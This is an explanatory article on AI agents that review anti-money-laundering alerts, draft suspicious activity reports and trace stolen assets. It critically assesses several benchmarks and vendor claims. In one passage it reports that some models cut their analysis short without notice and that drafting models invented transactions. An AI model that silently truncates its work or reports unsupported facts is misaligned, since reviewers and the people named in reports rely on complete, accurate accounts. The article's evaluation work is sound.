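# Human review of AI agents in financial crime investigations and asset tracing

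## How suspicious-activity reporting and asset tracing work

Money laundering means disguising criminal proceeds as honest income. Banks and other regulated firms are expected to watch their customers' payments for signs of it. When they suspect a crime, they send the authorities a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR), which many countries call a suspicious transaction report. Once money has gone, police, insolvency officers and fraud victims' lawyers use asset tracing to follow property or its proceeds from a known starting point to where the value is now.

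Suspicious-activity reporting and asset tracing consist largely of reading records and writing up conclusions. Firms have begun to give parts of this work to AI agents, which are language models that choose their own next steps and use tools, such as database queries, until they deliver a result. In human review, a person checks that result. How much the check matters depends on the result's consequences. Some results only inform a colleague, while others lead to a customer losing a bank account or someone's savings being frozen.

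### From alert to report

A bank's work begins with an alert, a flag that a customer or transaction needs examination. At a large bank, software usually raises the alert, either by comparing payments with rules and past behaviour (transaction monitoring) or by comparing names with sanctions lists (screening). Alerts also come from police inquiries and from staff who notice something odd. The American system rests on the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the US bank regulators' examination manual, gives examples of what the software's filters look for. One filter picks out cash transactions of around $3,000 that add up to $30,000 over 15 days, a pattern typical of someone staying under the $10,000 threshold at which banks must report cash automatically. The software can also flag harmless events, such as an inheritance,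 a gift or a house sale that brings in a sum unusual for the account.

An analyst then makes a first-level review, looking briefly at the customer and the payments, and either closes the alert with a reason or escalates it for deeper investigation. Estimates of how long this takes vary. *AML Alert Investigation Workflow*, a guide by the software vendor Sanction Scanner, puts it at five to ten minutes, but the same vendor's *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring* cites an average of 30 to 45 minutes from a 2025 benchmark by the research firm Everest Group. At the second level, a senior analyst examines the transaction history, the customer's profile and the other parties to the payments, which the vendor estimates takes two to eight hours.

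The investigator's findings go to a final decision-maker, who may be one person or a committee. In many firms it is the reporting officer, the named person responsible for the firm's SARs (the money laundering reporting officer in the UK, the BSA officer in the US). The standard for reporting is suspicion. A US bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they may involve illegal activity. FFIEC states that the bank need not confirm the underlying crime, which is a job for law enforcement, and its manual describes the decision as "an inherently subjective judgment". The bank must file within 30 days, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, counted from when a review finds the activity suspicious rather than from the software's alert.

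The manual also tells banks to document their decisions whether or not they file a SAR. In October 2025 FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that receives SARs, loosened this expectation by clarifying that the law does not require a record of a decision not to file, as JD Supra's *Suspicious Activity Reports* explains. A bank that relied fully on this clarification would keep the least documentation on the cases where it might have missed a crime.

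If the answer is yes, someone writes the report. Most of a SAR consists of fields for the subject's name and accounts, the dates, the type of activity and the filing institution. The narrative, which is the part that takes skill, explains who did what, when, where and how, and why the bank finds it suspicious. Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, cite a FinCEN estimate of 25 to 315 minutes for the final stages of preparation, depending on complexity. The narrative is the only place in the form that sums up the suspicion, and FFIEC warns that a wrong or disorganised one can make further analysis difficult or impossible.

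The report then goes to the country's financial intelligence unit (FIU), which receives and analyses SARs. In the United States this is FinCEN, which counted 4.8 million SARs in its review of fiscal year 2025, up from 4.7 million the year before. Banks and other deposit-takers filed 2.8 million of them, and money services businesses filed 1.26 million. Some 464 agencies can search the database directly. Investigators mostly use it to add to cases they already have. Of the cases that the criminal arm of the US tax authority opened in fiscal year 2025, 88.6% had a Bank Secrecy Act filing attached to the main subject, but only 11.7% of its investigations started from one.

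The bank does not tell the customer about a SAR, because telling anyone that one exists is tipping off, which is unlawful. The customer may notice if the bank closes the account. FFIEC expects banks to have criteria for when repeated SARs on an account should lead them to close it. Police can ask in writing for an account to stay open so they can monitor it, but the bank makes the final decision.

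### How many alerts come to nothing

FinCEN counts suspicious activity reports (SARs) but not alerts. Its revised estimate of what SARs cost the industry leaves out the work of reviewing alerts because it lacked sufficient information, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN’s Suspicious Activity Report Renewal Notice Seeks Public Comment*. The usual figures on alerts therefore come from parties with an interest in the result.

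The best-documented figures on alerts are old. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 Bank Policy Institute study, surveyed 19 of the trade group's member banks and found that in 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or roughly four reports for every hundred alerts. More recent figures are second-hand. Sanction Scanner reports that Everest Group estimates 85 to 90% of alerts are false positives, and that McKinsey estimates more than 90% are at most banks. True matches are even rarer in sanctions screening, with a median rate of 0.00004% in the Bank Policy Institute's survey.

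These numbers don't quite measure how many alerts are harmless. Several alerts can feed one report, which makes the yield look lower than it is, and an unknown share of the alerts that analysts closed deserved a deeper look. Still, nobody seriously disputes that the great majority of alerts lead nowhere, so agreement with the banks' final outcomes is not enough on its own to judge an automated reviewer. On the 2017 figures, software that closed every alert unread would agree with those outcomes about 96% of the time and catch no one. *Cutting Through The AI Hype Cycle* (Drozd, 2024) quotes an anonymous source with the same complaint, that using a model to cut false positives is like building one "to find hay in a haystack".

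The survey also found that, among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs drew a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. This is separate from the 4% figure discussed earlier. It understates how much investigators use the reports, because they can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank.

### From a starting clue to recovered property

Asset tracing starts from something known, such as a fraudulent transfer, the name of a suspect's company or an address on a blockchain (the public ledger that records cryptocurrency transfers). The investigator follows the value from there through bank records, company and property registers, court files and ledger entries. Each step raises the harder question of attribution, which means linking an account, company or blockchain address to a real person or organisation. In Financier Worldwide's *Strategies for effective asset tracing* (2026),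 a round table of practitioners, the investigator Joana Rego describes blockchain tools as "strong on movement, weak on meaning". They show where coins went, but cannot by themselves show who controls the wallet or whether a court could reach it.

Identifying an asset's owner often depends on finding where a hidden corporate structure connects to a transparent one. Marisol Gonzalez, another investigator at the round table, gives the example of Brazil, where rules may force foreign companies to confirm their shareholders. A search there can reveal who owns a company registered in Uruguay, which is more secretive. She also looks at the people involved, because a front company with perfect paperwork may have a director who is a close friend of the target and has no background in the business.

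Once investigators can show a link, they try to get the property frozen so that the holder cannot move it during the case. The state then confiscates it or a claimant wins it through the civil courts, and the last step is returning it to the victims. Confiscation does not always require a conviction. Jason Williamson, a lawyer on the same panel, mentions a 2025 British case in which authorities recovered over £4 million in cryptoassets linked to hacking by proceeding against the property itself.

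### The public route

The faster of the two channels available to states runs between FIUs, which share intelligence through a network called the Egmont Group. FinCEN received 1,131 requests from foreign counterparts in fiscal 2025 and sent 539. Through its Rapid Response Program for victims of cyber-enabled fraud, it also asks foreign FIUs to stop payments that have just left the country. Victims reported $362.6 million to the program that year. Partners froze $182.2 million, and $95.5 million of that, about a quarter of the amount reported, went back to victims within the year.

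Mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state asks another for evidence or an asset freeze, is slow. Simões (2026), in *INTERPOL Silver Notices*, attributes the delays to evidentiary thresholds and procedures that differ from country to country, and notes that criminals can move funds through several jurisdictions in hours.

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, built the Silver Notice for the stage before such a request, when police do not yet know what a suspect owns abroad. A country asks for information about a named person's assets, and INTERPOL staff check the request against its rules, including the ban on political cases, before circulating it. A notice goes to all 196 member countries, as INTERPOL explained at the launch in January 2025, while a "diffusion" can go to selected countries. Police in the receiving countries search their own records and reply.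 According to Gândul's *Notificarea argintie*, a Romanian press report, the person named must face a possible sentence of at least four years. The notice does not give anyone the power to freeze or seize assets. Simões stresses that countries must use their own laws and courts for that.

The first Silver Notice, in which Italy asked about a senior mafia member, led to more than $1.7 million in cash, real estate, vehicles and cattle in Brazil, according to INTERPOL's *Silver Notice*. INTERPOL's members voted to make the tool permanent on 30 November 2026. By then, more than 300 notices and diffusions had sought assets worth $2.5 billion, drawn about 4,000 responses and led to just over $55 million, the Hong Kong government reported in *Crime asset alert goes permanent* (2026). That is about 2% of the sum sought, and it counts assets that police traced or identified but may not have recovered.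 INTERPOL's secretary general told the press that 99% of criminal assets go unrecovered, but did not explain how the figure was calculated. *Interpol adds Silver Notice to track criminal assets across borders* (Leung, 2026) also quotes Ben Keith, a lawyer who contests INTERPOL alerts, warning that authoritarian governments could use the new notice to hunt down dissidents and journalists.

### The private route

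A defrauded company can hire lawyers and investigators without waiting for the police. When a business collapses, an insolvency officer collects what it owned, including what its managers took out, for its creditors. These private investigators and insolvency officers have no access to SARs or police channels, so they go to court. In England and countries that follow its law, a Norwich Pharmacal order makes a third party caught up in the wrongdoing, typically a bank, hand over information about the wrongdoer. A freezing order stops the assets from being moved or sold. Financier Worldwide's panel also cites insolvency powers, the recognition of foreign proceedings, and human sources such as former business partners.

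Gonzalez prefers to map the whole network before anyone files anything, because a formal step can warn the target and leave time to move the money. The claimant also pays for every search. Rego says that locating an asset is often the easy part, and that clients have too often paid to identify assets they could never recover.

### Scoring models and agents

Banks used machine learning long before they had agents, mostly in scoring models. A scoring model takes a fixed set of inputs, such as payment sizes and countries, and returns a number, such as the probability that an account is being used for fraud. People or rules then determine what happens next. An agent receives a task, reads the alert, decides what to look up, and runs the searches. It may look elsewhere based on what it finds before it writes its answer. Naik and colleagues describe a design that uses both. Decision-tree models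 estimate which types of crime a case resembles, and language-model agents then plan the inquiry, consult news and sanctions lists, and draft the narrative. A reviewer can question a score as a single number, but reviewing an agent's work may also require checking which records it opened and whether each sentence is supported by one of them.

Their system keeps a human in the loop, meaning that an output takes effect only after a person approves it. Investigators receive the draft and revise it, and the agent does not file it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Ordinary transaction monitoring already works this way. The software lets millions of payments through without anyone looking at them, and staff test the filters from time to time and change them when they miss things. A bank that let an agent close low-risk alerts and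 checked samples afterwards would be extending this arrangement from payments to alerts.

Tracing firms make bolder claims. Gonzalez describes dozens of agents querying hundreds of databases at once and speeding up database research 10 to 20 times. These are her own trade's methods, and she gives no published measurements. She also concedes that faster research does not by itself help victims recover more.

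### Two kinds of error

A mistake in an investigation can harm an innocent customer or leave a crime unreported. Which of these happens, and whether anyone discovers the mistake, depends on the investigation's output.

| Output | Who feels it first | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alert closed | Nobody the bank can see | A crime goes unreported and its victims stay unprotected |
| Report filed | The person named, who does not know | An innocent person's details sit in a database that police search |
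| Account closed | The customer | An innocent person loses banking services and cannot learn of any SAR behind the decision |
| Assets frozen | Whoever holds or owns them | An innocent owner cannot use the property until a court or authority releases it |

A SAR is not a finding of guilt, as the Bank Policy Institute points out, and most people named in one will probably never be affected by it. A bank that reports on weaker suspicion will miss fewer crimes but name more innocent people. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks, says that firms have gradually lowered their threshold for filing. A "defensive" SAR can protect the bank from its regulator while giving the police little useful information.

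Earlier in the process, analysts are under pressure to close alerts instead. Nearly everything in their queue is harmless, and closing an alert is the quickest way to shorten it. American examiners are aware of this pressure, and under the FFIEC checklist they use, a bank should not tailor its volume of alerts solely to the staff it has. A customer who loses an account may complain, but a wrongly closed alert produces no complaint, so the bank has no way of knowing how many there are unless it re-examines a sample of its closed files.

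## AI agents that review alerts and draft reports

Some banks now let AI agents close alerts or prepare them for closing. The UK's Starling Bank has an agent that picks up an alert, investigates it, writes the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026). Starling has not disclosed how much people review those decisions. The American software company FIS developed an agent with help from the AI company Anthropic and has offered it to any US bank since October 2026. This agent only makes recommendations, and an analyst must confirm them before a case closes, according to The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026).

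Neither announcement included an error rate. The public evidence on how well agents do this work comes from one detailed research paper and a few tests, mostly by companies with a commercial interest in the results.

### How one system drafts a report

Naik and colleagues built Co-Investigator AI, which they described in September 2025, after finding that general-purpose models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, could not reliably draft SAR narratives from raw case data. The drafts were coherent when the case was simple and followed a standard pattern. When a case had several subjects, overlapping crimes and a long transaction history, the models made up interactions and transactions, even when explicitly told to add nothing. Correcting the drafts took all the time the models had saved. Newer models may invent less, but this failure is why Co-Investigator AI splits the job among specialised agents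 and includes a check at the end.

Suppose an alert concerns an elderly customer who has started sending large sums to someone new. Software first collects the transactions, account details, customer identifiers and risk signals, and turns them into a structured summary. The later steps work from this summary, so if it omits a payment, the agents in those steps will probably never receive it.

The next step is to mask names and other sensitive details, because the system uses outside companies' language models and a bank cannot freely send those companies its customers' confidential information. A smaller model runs first to find and mask these details. The system restores them in the draft so that the investigator can read it, then masks them again before the draft goes to any external feedback system. Naik and colleagues do not report how often the masking misses a name. They also do not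 explain how the system can mask names and still search the news for the customer, which presumably requires the real name.

The system then estimates what kind of crime the case resembles. One set of tools scans the records for red flags, such as odd log-ins or payments that don't fit the customer. The scoring models turn those flags into a ranked list of crime types, each with a confidence score. For the elderly customer, financial exploitation might rank first and a romance scam second.

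A planning agent uses the ranking to choose which specialist agents to start. There are seven of them, and they cover:

- patterns typical of transaction fraud
- the number and speed of payments
- high-risk countries
- the wording of messages and payment notes
- unusual locations
- the account's history
- disputed payments

The investigator can also influence which specialists the planning agent starts. Starting only some of them saves work, but if the initial ranking is wrong, the agent may never start the specialist that would have found the relevant evidence.

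Another agent searches outside the bank, in news reports, sanctions lists and regulators' warnings. It connects to these sources through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking language models to tools and data. A separate tool looks for hidden links between accounts. It could show, for example, that the elderly customer's new payee also receives money from other pensioners.

The drafting agent combines all this into a narrative and writes out its reasoning as it goes, with scores for the strength of the evidence. OpenAI's *evidence grounded aml agent with bedrock*, a sample program for developers, also separates analysis from writing, with one agent for the analysis and an optional second one for the draft.

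Before the investigator gets the draft, a checking agent compares it with the specialists' findings. The agent also compares the draft's amounts, dates, places and identities with the summary from the first step, and looks for elements that regulators require. It flags any mismatch for the investigator.

This should catch a drafting agent that turns $9,000 into $90,000. It is much less likely to catch a mistake in the summary itself, because the checker treats the summary as correct. Using a different model to reread the documents may not help either. TechCentral's *What happens when your onboarding AI gets it wrong?* reports that SprintHive, a South African technology vendor, tested the leading models on real bank statements, and every one of them misclassified the same transaction. SprintHive concluded that no single model is safe without a validation system around it, though it has a commercial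 interest in that conclusion. But if models tend to make the same mistakes, agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two people.

Finally, the investigator edits the draft, and the system records the changes and uses them in further rounds of drafting. It also keeps past narratives in memory so that new ones are consistent with them. An error that an investigator has approved once could therefore reappear in later reports.

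Repeated redrafting by an AI agent can make a report less accurate. FinTech Global's *AI can spot AML risk, but it can’t take the fall* (2026) cites DELEGATE-52, a Microsoft study of 19 models in 52 professional fields, in which leading models reduced the accuracy of the documents they worked on by an average of 25%. The article presents the views of Leo RegTech, a compliance software firm, and the study was not specifically about SARs. Still, the finding is a reason to check the final version of a narrative even if an investigator has already checked the first.

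### What the investigators' ratings measure

Six experienced investigators from a global fintech company rated Co-Investigator AI's drafts on a scale of 1 to 5. They gave an average of 3.52 for narrative completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. Among the specialist agents, the one for unusual locations scored 5 and the one for transaction analysis scored 3.50.

Naik and colleagues divide each score by five and present it as a percentage. In their conclusion, they report 3.52 as a draft that is "70% complete on average" and 3.06 as a time saving of around 61%. These claims don't follow from the ratings. An efficiency score of 3.06 means that investigators found the drafts moderately helpful, and the paper reports no measurements of how long anyone took. The conversion also inflates the scores, because even the worst possible rating, 1, becomes 20%. If the worst rating counted as zero and the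 best as 100, efficiency would score about 52%. The paper also describes the "100%" for unusual locations as perfect accuracy, but it means that the raters were fully satisfied.

The paper does not report how many drafts the investigators rated, and it has no comparison group of investigators writing the same reports without help. It also doesn't count the false statements in the drafts or report whether the raters checked them against the original records. If they didn't, a well-written false statement could have earned a high mark. The raters may not have been fully independent, since the paper credits an investigations team with input that helped shape the system.

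Before the system went live, the developers also used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to compare the system's drafts with narratives that investigators had written. They report consistently high scores but give no figures.

Co-Investigator AI drafts reports, which is the last part of the process, so even a perfect result in its evaluation would not show whether an agent would have escalated the right alerts.

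### Deciding which alerts to escalate

L1 AML Bench tests that earlier decision. Bretton AI, an American company that sells AI services to banks, gave 14 leading models 79 first-level alert investigations. To pass a case, a model had to make the right escalation decision and leave an accurate record that could justify it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, passing 43%, as Randall reported in *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon followed with 40%, Claude Opus 5.5 with 37%, GPT-6 Astra with 34% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 33%. These were among the strongest models of late 2026, so old technology doesn't explain the low scores.

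The pass rate reflects two kinds of failure. The models matched the human analysts' decision in 65% of all attempts, but only 28% of attempts also had an adequate record. So 35% of attempts reached the wrong decision, and another 37% reached the right one without properly justifying it. The second kind of failure matters to a bank because a reviewer with an inadequate record can't tell a sound decision from a lucky one without repeating much of the investigation.

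The models did much worse on complicated cases, with an average pass rate of 13% when an alert involved ten or more counterparties (the people and companies on the other side of the payments). In 24 of the 79 cases, every model failed, so even a bank that picked the best model for each case would have passed only 70% of them.

For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of wrong decisions came from poor judgment rather than errors in the data. The models often identified the warning signs but drew the wrong conclusion. Better access to records would therefore fix only a minority of their wrong decisions.

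Eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they flagged harmless activity. Missing an escalation is the worse error for a bank because it usually ends the inquiry, whereas an unnecessary escalation goes to a second analyst who can correct it.

Bretton used human decisions as the answer key, so its results measure agreement with analysts, not whether a crime took place. A model that correctly disagreed with a mistaken analyst would be marked wrong. The 24 cases that every model failed are therefore worth rechecking. Most are probably just hard, but the human answer may be wrong in a few.

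The 65% figure also depends on the mix of cases, so a bank can't assume a 35% error rate on its own alerts. If half the cases deserved escalation, a coin toss would match the analysts 50% of the time. In a real queue, closing every alert would match final outcomes about 96% of the time, based on the Bank Policy Institute's figures.

Bretton has a commercial interest in the finding that general-purpose models struggle on their own, because it offers banks completed investigations by "AI agents and experienced investigators", according to its *AI-native financial crime operations*. The accounting firm Kaufman Rossin reviewed Bretton's agents and noted that they add fixed rules and mandatory human review to the language model's reasoning, according to The Paypers' *Kaufman Rossin validates Bretton AI agents*.

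The company's marketing was more optimistic about first-level work. When it launched a product for complex cases in February, Bretton AI (2026) wrote that AI workflows "excel at automating" high-volume first-level reviews, whereas second-level investigations needed experienced people. Both claims could be true if the added rules and each bank's policies make up the difference. Randall's account gives no score for Bretton's own agents, so it doesn't settle the question.

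A smaller test also found frequent errors. Cove Labs, an AI evaluation firm, tested models from four leading providers on 110 fraud scenarios written by experts, checking whether they could identify possible financial crime and recommend the right next steps. Even the best model got one in three risk ratings wrong (O'Donoghue, *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong*). A written scenario gives a model most of the facts, so these errors probably also come mainly from judgment. Cove Labs also has a commercial interest, since bad results make its evaluations look more necessary. The one-in-three figure is close to Bretton's 35%, but the tasks differ, and a wrong risk rating is not necessarily a wrong decision on escalation.

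### Searching for bad news about a company

Ahn, Eber and Jagarlamudi (2026) report a more favourable result in *KYBench* for adverse-media search, in which an analyst looks online for signs that a business has been involved in fraud, sanctions violations or other wrongdoing. They tested eight models in 31 configurations on 47 real businesses, ranging from small firms with a clean record to companies with fraud convictions or links to organised crime. Compliance practitioners had already recorded their findings on each business in nine risk categories.

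One of the scores combines precision, the share of reported items that are right, with recall, the share of all right items that were reported. The standard formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ahn and colleagues adjust the score so that an agent gets credit for a genuine finding that the human missed. This is fairer to the agents than Bretton's approach, but it makes the score depend on how well someone verifies the new findings. GPT-5.2 Pro scored highest, at 90.3%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 87.7%.

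The top score is hard to reconcile with the same model's other figures. Ahn and colleagues report a precision of 66.7% and a recall of 43.8% for GPT-5.2 Pro, which gives an F1 of about 53%. Even if all its false positives were genuine discoveries, the formula would give only about 70%. The way they averaged the results may explain the difference, but they don't provide an explanation.

A separate model scored reports by the agents and by human analysts out of 20, without knowing who had written them. The agents averaged 14.60 and the analysts 13.50. The model could search the web to check what evidence existed, so its scores were not based on style alone. For example, it marked down a human report on Ozy Media, whose chief executive was convicted of securities fraud. The analyst had recorded two news articles about the conviction as if they covered only allegations. Still, a language model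 may give higher scores to writing that resembles that of other language models, and a panel of human judges would have been more convincing.

In another part of the test, a judge model read pairs of reports on the same business and picked the stronger one. Its choices produced a ranking like the one used for chess players. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that clear, confident reports tend to win even when the other report has more evidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the lowest adjusted F1 of any model, at 72.2%, but still ranked above the human analysts.

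None of the agents' false positives rested on an invented source, though the agents may still have described some sources incorrectly. This is much better than what Naik and colleagues saw in their first trials, perhaps because the models were newer and a search task requires a source for each finding. In 69% of the false positives, the agent had found something real that a human would have set aside, such as an old story or an unproven allegation. Ahn and colleagues conclude that agents "flag too eagerly", but they base this on false positives, which are by definition cases of flagging too much. Their conclusion therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Bretton's finding that most models missed escalations more often than they escalated needlessly. Ahn and colleagues also say that a fully automatic agent misses enough cases to need a human backstop.

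The agents were not always consistent. Ahn and colleagues ran three of them three times on every business, and the Claude Opus 4.6 agent gave the same verdicts 83.3% of the time. In one case, it found the same settled and dismissed discrimination lawsuit against an oilfield company in all three runs, but treated it as adverse news only once. The researchers say senior analysts disagree about as often. Small changes in the instructions also affected performance. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to "identify regulatory and financial crime risks" instead of to "research adverse media" raised its adjusted F1 from 77.1% to 87.1%. A bank should therefore retest an agent after rewording its instructions.

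KYBench comes from the research arm of Taktile, which sells decision software to financial firms and so benefits from evidence that agents are ready for use. All the agents used a search service called Parallel, which the paper praises for ranking official records above news coverage. Agents with an ordinary search engine might do worse.

### Five ways a draft can be wrong

These studies point to five kinds of error in an agent's output. A careful reader can spot some of them in the draft, but finding the others requires checking the underlying records. The examples below use a hypothetical alert about cash deposits by a garden centre's owner.

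| Error | Example | Can a reader of the draft alone notice it? | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or misread fact | The draft mentions a phone call in which the owner refused to explain the deposits, but no call took place | Only if it contradicts something else in the draft | Call log, bank statements |
| Right facts, wrong conclusion | The draft lists twelve deposits just under $10,000 and recommends closing the alert with no explanation | Yes | The draft itself |
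| Exculpatory context left out | The draft describes a jump in cash deposits in April but not the same jump every spring | No, although the reader may think to ask | Account history |
| Wrong person matched by name | The draft attributes a fraud conviction to the owner that belongs to someone with the same name | Only if a detail such as age or address doesn't fit | Court record, identity documents |
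| Fluent narrative that hides a gap | The draft calls the owner's payments normal, but the agent looked at only six of fourteen counterparties | No | Log of the records the agent opened |

Poor judgment (second row) caused most of the wrong decisions in Bretton's test. It is also the error that a person can most easily catch by reading the draft, but only if the draft includes the facts that weigh against the agent's conclusion and the reviewer considers them before accepting the recommendation.

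Missing context is harder to catch. FIS says its agent compares each alert with what is normal for the customer, so it can distinguish patterns such as a seasonal rise in cash from deposits deliberately kept below the reporting threshold. If an agent skips that comparison, its draft can give a false impression even when every sentence is true. An agent that recommends closing an alert can also leave out an incriminating fact, which results in a missed escalation.

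Mistaken identity was rare in KYBench, at 1.5% of false positives. But that test covered companies, and private individuals with common names may be harder to tell apart.

Gaps can occur because a language model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, and a long investigation may exceed that limit. In KYBench, GPT-5.2 Pro failed to complete more than 20% of complex cases when allowed 30 steps. Ahn and colleagues warn that some models cut their analysis short without notice, so an agent can pass tests on short cases and then fail on long ones. Bretton's 13% pass rate on cases with many counterparties shows that long cases are a weak point, whether or not the text limit was the cause.

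FIS has its agent link each statement to the record, document or cheque image it came from. Reviewers can then check for invented facts much more quickly, and can catch mistaken identity if they open the link and compare the details. The links help little with the errors in the third and fifth rows of the table, because when the agent leaves out a fact, the draft has no sentence to link. To find those errors, a reviewer has to look at the customer's records independently of the draft and compare them with the list of what the agent opened.

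## AI agents that trace assets across borders

An alert concerns one customer, and the bank already holds most of the records an agent needs to review it. A trace, by contrast, starts from a stolen payment and can branch into hundreds of thousands of later payments, some in countries where the investigator has no right to see any records. The agent therefore has to keep choosing which branches to follow and decide when to stop.

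Most of the public evidence on how well agents trace assets across borders comes from cryptocurrency thefts. Anyone can read a public blockchain, so researchers can compare an agent's answer with the records. There is much less evidence about bank accounts and companies.

### How an agent follows stolen cryptocurrency

*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called AMLAgent on thefts on Ethereum, one of the largest public blockchains. In each round of AMLAgent's search, a language model reads the results so far and chooses one or more queries. Software then runs the queries and adds their results for the model to read in the next round.

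The agent begins with a few known transfers, including payments into the thief's accounts and, where available, one transfer from further along the trail. Its instructions are to work forward from the theft and backward from the later transfer until it can connect them, and then to examine the other branches.

An agent queries an account for its incoming and outgoing transfers, picks the recipients worth following, and then does the same with their accounts. A busy account has several pages of transfers, and an agent that reads only the first page misses recipients who appear only on later ones.

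The hard part of tracing is showing that two transfers belong together, because an outgoing payment from an Ethereum account, like one from a bank account, carries no note of which incoming payment funded it. *FlowShield* (Fu, Deppeler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the 2025 theft at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The ledger doesn't show whether a payment of 89 ether (Ethereum's currency) traces back to an earlier transfer of 58 ether or to a swap involving 200,000 DAI, a token tied to the US dollar.

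Swaps are easier to recognise because both halves happen in one transaction. If an account sends one token and receives a different one in the same transaction, the FlowShield software records a swap, and the trace can continue in the new token. The software also recognises transfers through a bridge, a service that moves value from one blockchain to another, but only if the recipient is a known bridge and the transaction's log includes the destination. A thief who uses an unfamiliar bridge may therefore end the trace.

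Identifying a split requires more judgment. If 100 ether arrives in an account and payments of 60 and 40 leave an hour later, the thief has probably divided the money, unless the account already held other funds. AMLBench gives the agent tools that suggest possible swaps and splits, and instructs it to check each suggestion against the transfers.

The agent stops when the records no longer support another step or when it is running out of rounds. It then submits a list of the transfers it considers part of the case, with a reason for stopping. To trace a 2021 theft from Vulcan Forged, a blockchain gaming company, the agent started from nine transfers. It found a transaction that exchanged stolen PYR tokens for ether, then followed the ether. All 712 transfers it submitted matched the researchers' answer key.

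### Tracing through banks and companies

Outside the blockchain, an agent can search company registers, land registers, court files and news reports, but it can't freely query accounts. It can also compare old and new register extracts to see when a director or shareholder changed. The aim is usually to find the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company and whose name may not appear in any of its paperwork.

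Registers differ in what they reveal, and the rules keep changing. Financier Worldwide's panel notes that the UK requires foreign entities that own property there to disclose their beneficial owners, although compliance has gaps. The United States has rolled back its reporting requirements for domestic companies. When an agent finds no owner, the company may be exempt, it may have ignored the law, or the agent may have searched for the wrong spelling. If the agent reports only that it found nobody, the reader can't tell why.

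An agent can miss an owner even when registers are complete. Suppose Anna owns 60% of company B, which owns 40% of company C, which owns a villa. Multiplying the shares gives Anna 24% of C, just below the 25% threshold that many countries use for disclosure. But Anna controls B, so a test based on control would attribute all of B's 40% to her. An agent that only multiplied percentages would leave her out. It would also miss an owner who uses a nominee, someone who holds shares on another person's behalf, if only a private contract records the arrangement.

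Matching names across scripts can produce both missed matches and false ones. Written Arabic usually omits short vowels, so one man's name can appear in Latin letters as Mohammed, Muhammad or Mohamed, and an exact search for one spelling misses the others. With Chinese names, false matches are the greater danger, because many names written with different characters become the same "Li Wei" in Latin letters. Investigators can reduce both errors by keeping the name in its original script and requiring a second detail to match, such as a date of birth. Public registers don't always provide the full date. The UK's company register, for example, publishes only the month and year.

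The most useful records, such as bank statements and the documents a customer supplied when opening an account, are confidential. An agent can suggest which bank to ask and draft the application, but the search cannot continue until a court or authority decides. Guessing the wrong bank also costs far more than a wasted blockchain query, because the claimant will have paid lawyers to pursue a bank that holds none of the assets.

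Joana Rego, one of the panel's investigators, considers AI useful for triage, which means sorting large volumes of records and suggesting where to look next. She warns that it misses context and can produce "confident but wrong conclusions". The panel gives no error rates for this kind of work. The detailed tests of tracing agents cover public blockchains, where records are easiest to obtain.

### How AMLAgent performed on 24 thefts

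AMLBench consists of 24 real incidents from 2018 to 2025, with 5.05 million transfer records in total. The smallest case has 32 records and the largest, Bybit, has 2.62 million. The records include unrelated activity around the thieves' accounts, so the agent has to work out which records belong to the case. The researchers have labels showing which transfers were part of the laundering, but the agent doesn't see these labels.

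Fu and colleagues ran AMLAgent with GPT-6 Astra once on each case and allowed it up to 50 rounds. They scored its final list for precision and recall, as in the tests of adverse-media searches, but counted individual transfers:

precision = labelled transfers submitted / all transfers submitted

recall = labelled transfers submitted / all labelled transfers

Mean precision was 80.82% and mean recall was 59.74%. These averages hide enormous differences between cases.

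| Case | Records | Labelled | Submitted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium Finance | 50 | 45 | 45 | 97.78% | 97.78% |
| Vulcan Forged | 3,911 | 1,090 | 712 | 100% | 65.32% |
| BadgerDAO | 252 | 189 | 6 | 16.67% | 0.53% |
| ATO | 334 | 51 | 333 | 15.32% | 100% |
| Bybit | 2,616,736 | 199,518 | 2,085 | 94.20% | 0.98% |
| Upbit | 2,303,765 | 431,719 | 1,800 | 85.17% | 0.36% |

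Mean recall gives a theft with 20 labelled transfers the same weight as one with 431,719. Across all 24 cases combined, the agent found about 12,000 of 691,539 labelled transfers, a recall of 1.7%. Three huge cases (Upbit, Bybit and PlusToken) account for almost all the missing transfers. In the other 21 cases, the agent found about 62%. Mean recall is therefore a fair guide to the agent's performance on small and medium-sized thefts, but a very poor one for the largest.

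### Accurate lists that miss most of the money trail

In the Bybit case, the agent submitted about 1,964 correct transfers and 121 that the researchers hadn't labelled. It missed more than 197,000 labelled transfers. It missed most of these because its queries had returned only 2.19% of the labelled transfers by the time it stopped. It also left out more than half of the labelled transfers that its queries had returned.

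The agent had used 48 of its 50 rounds, so it could not have continued much longer. At the same pace, it would have needed about 2,200 rounds to see every labelled transfer. On Upbit, it stopped after 34 rounds with most of the trail unexplored. The 16 unused rounds wouldn't have helped much, since at its earlier pace it would still have seen less than 1% of the labelled transfers. A language model that reads the records a few pages at a time is too slow for thefts of this size.

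A reviewer who checked only the submitted list couldn't tell that transfers were missing from it. If she opened all 2,085 Bybit transfers on the list, she would find about 94% of them correct and might reasonably conclude that the agent had done well.

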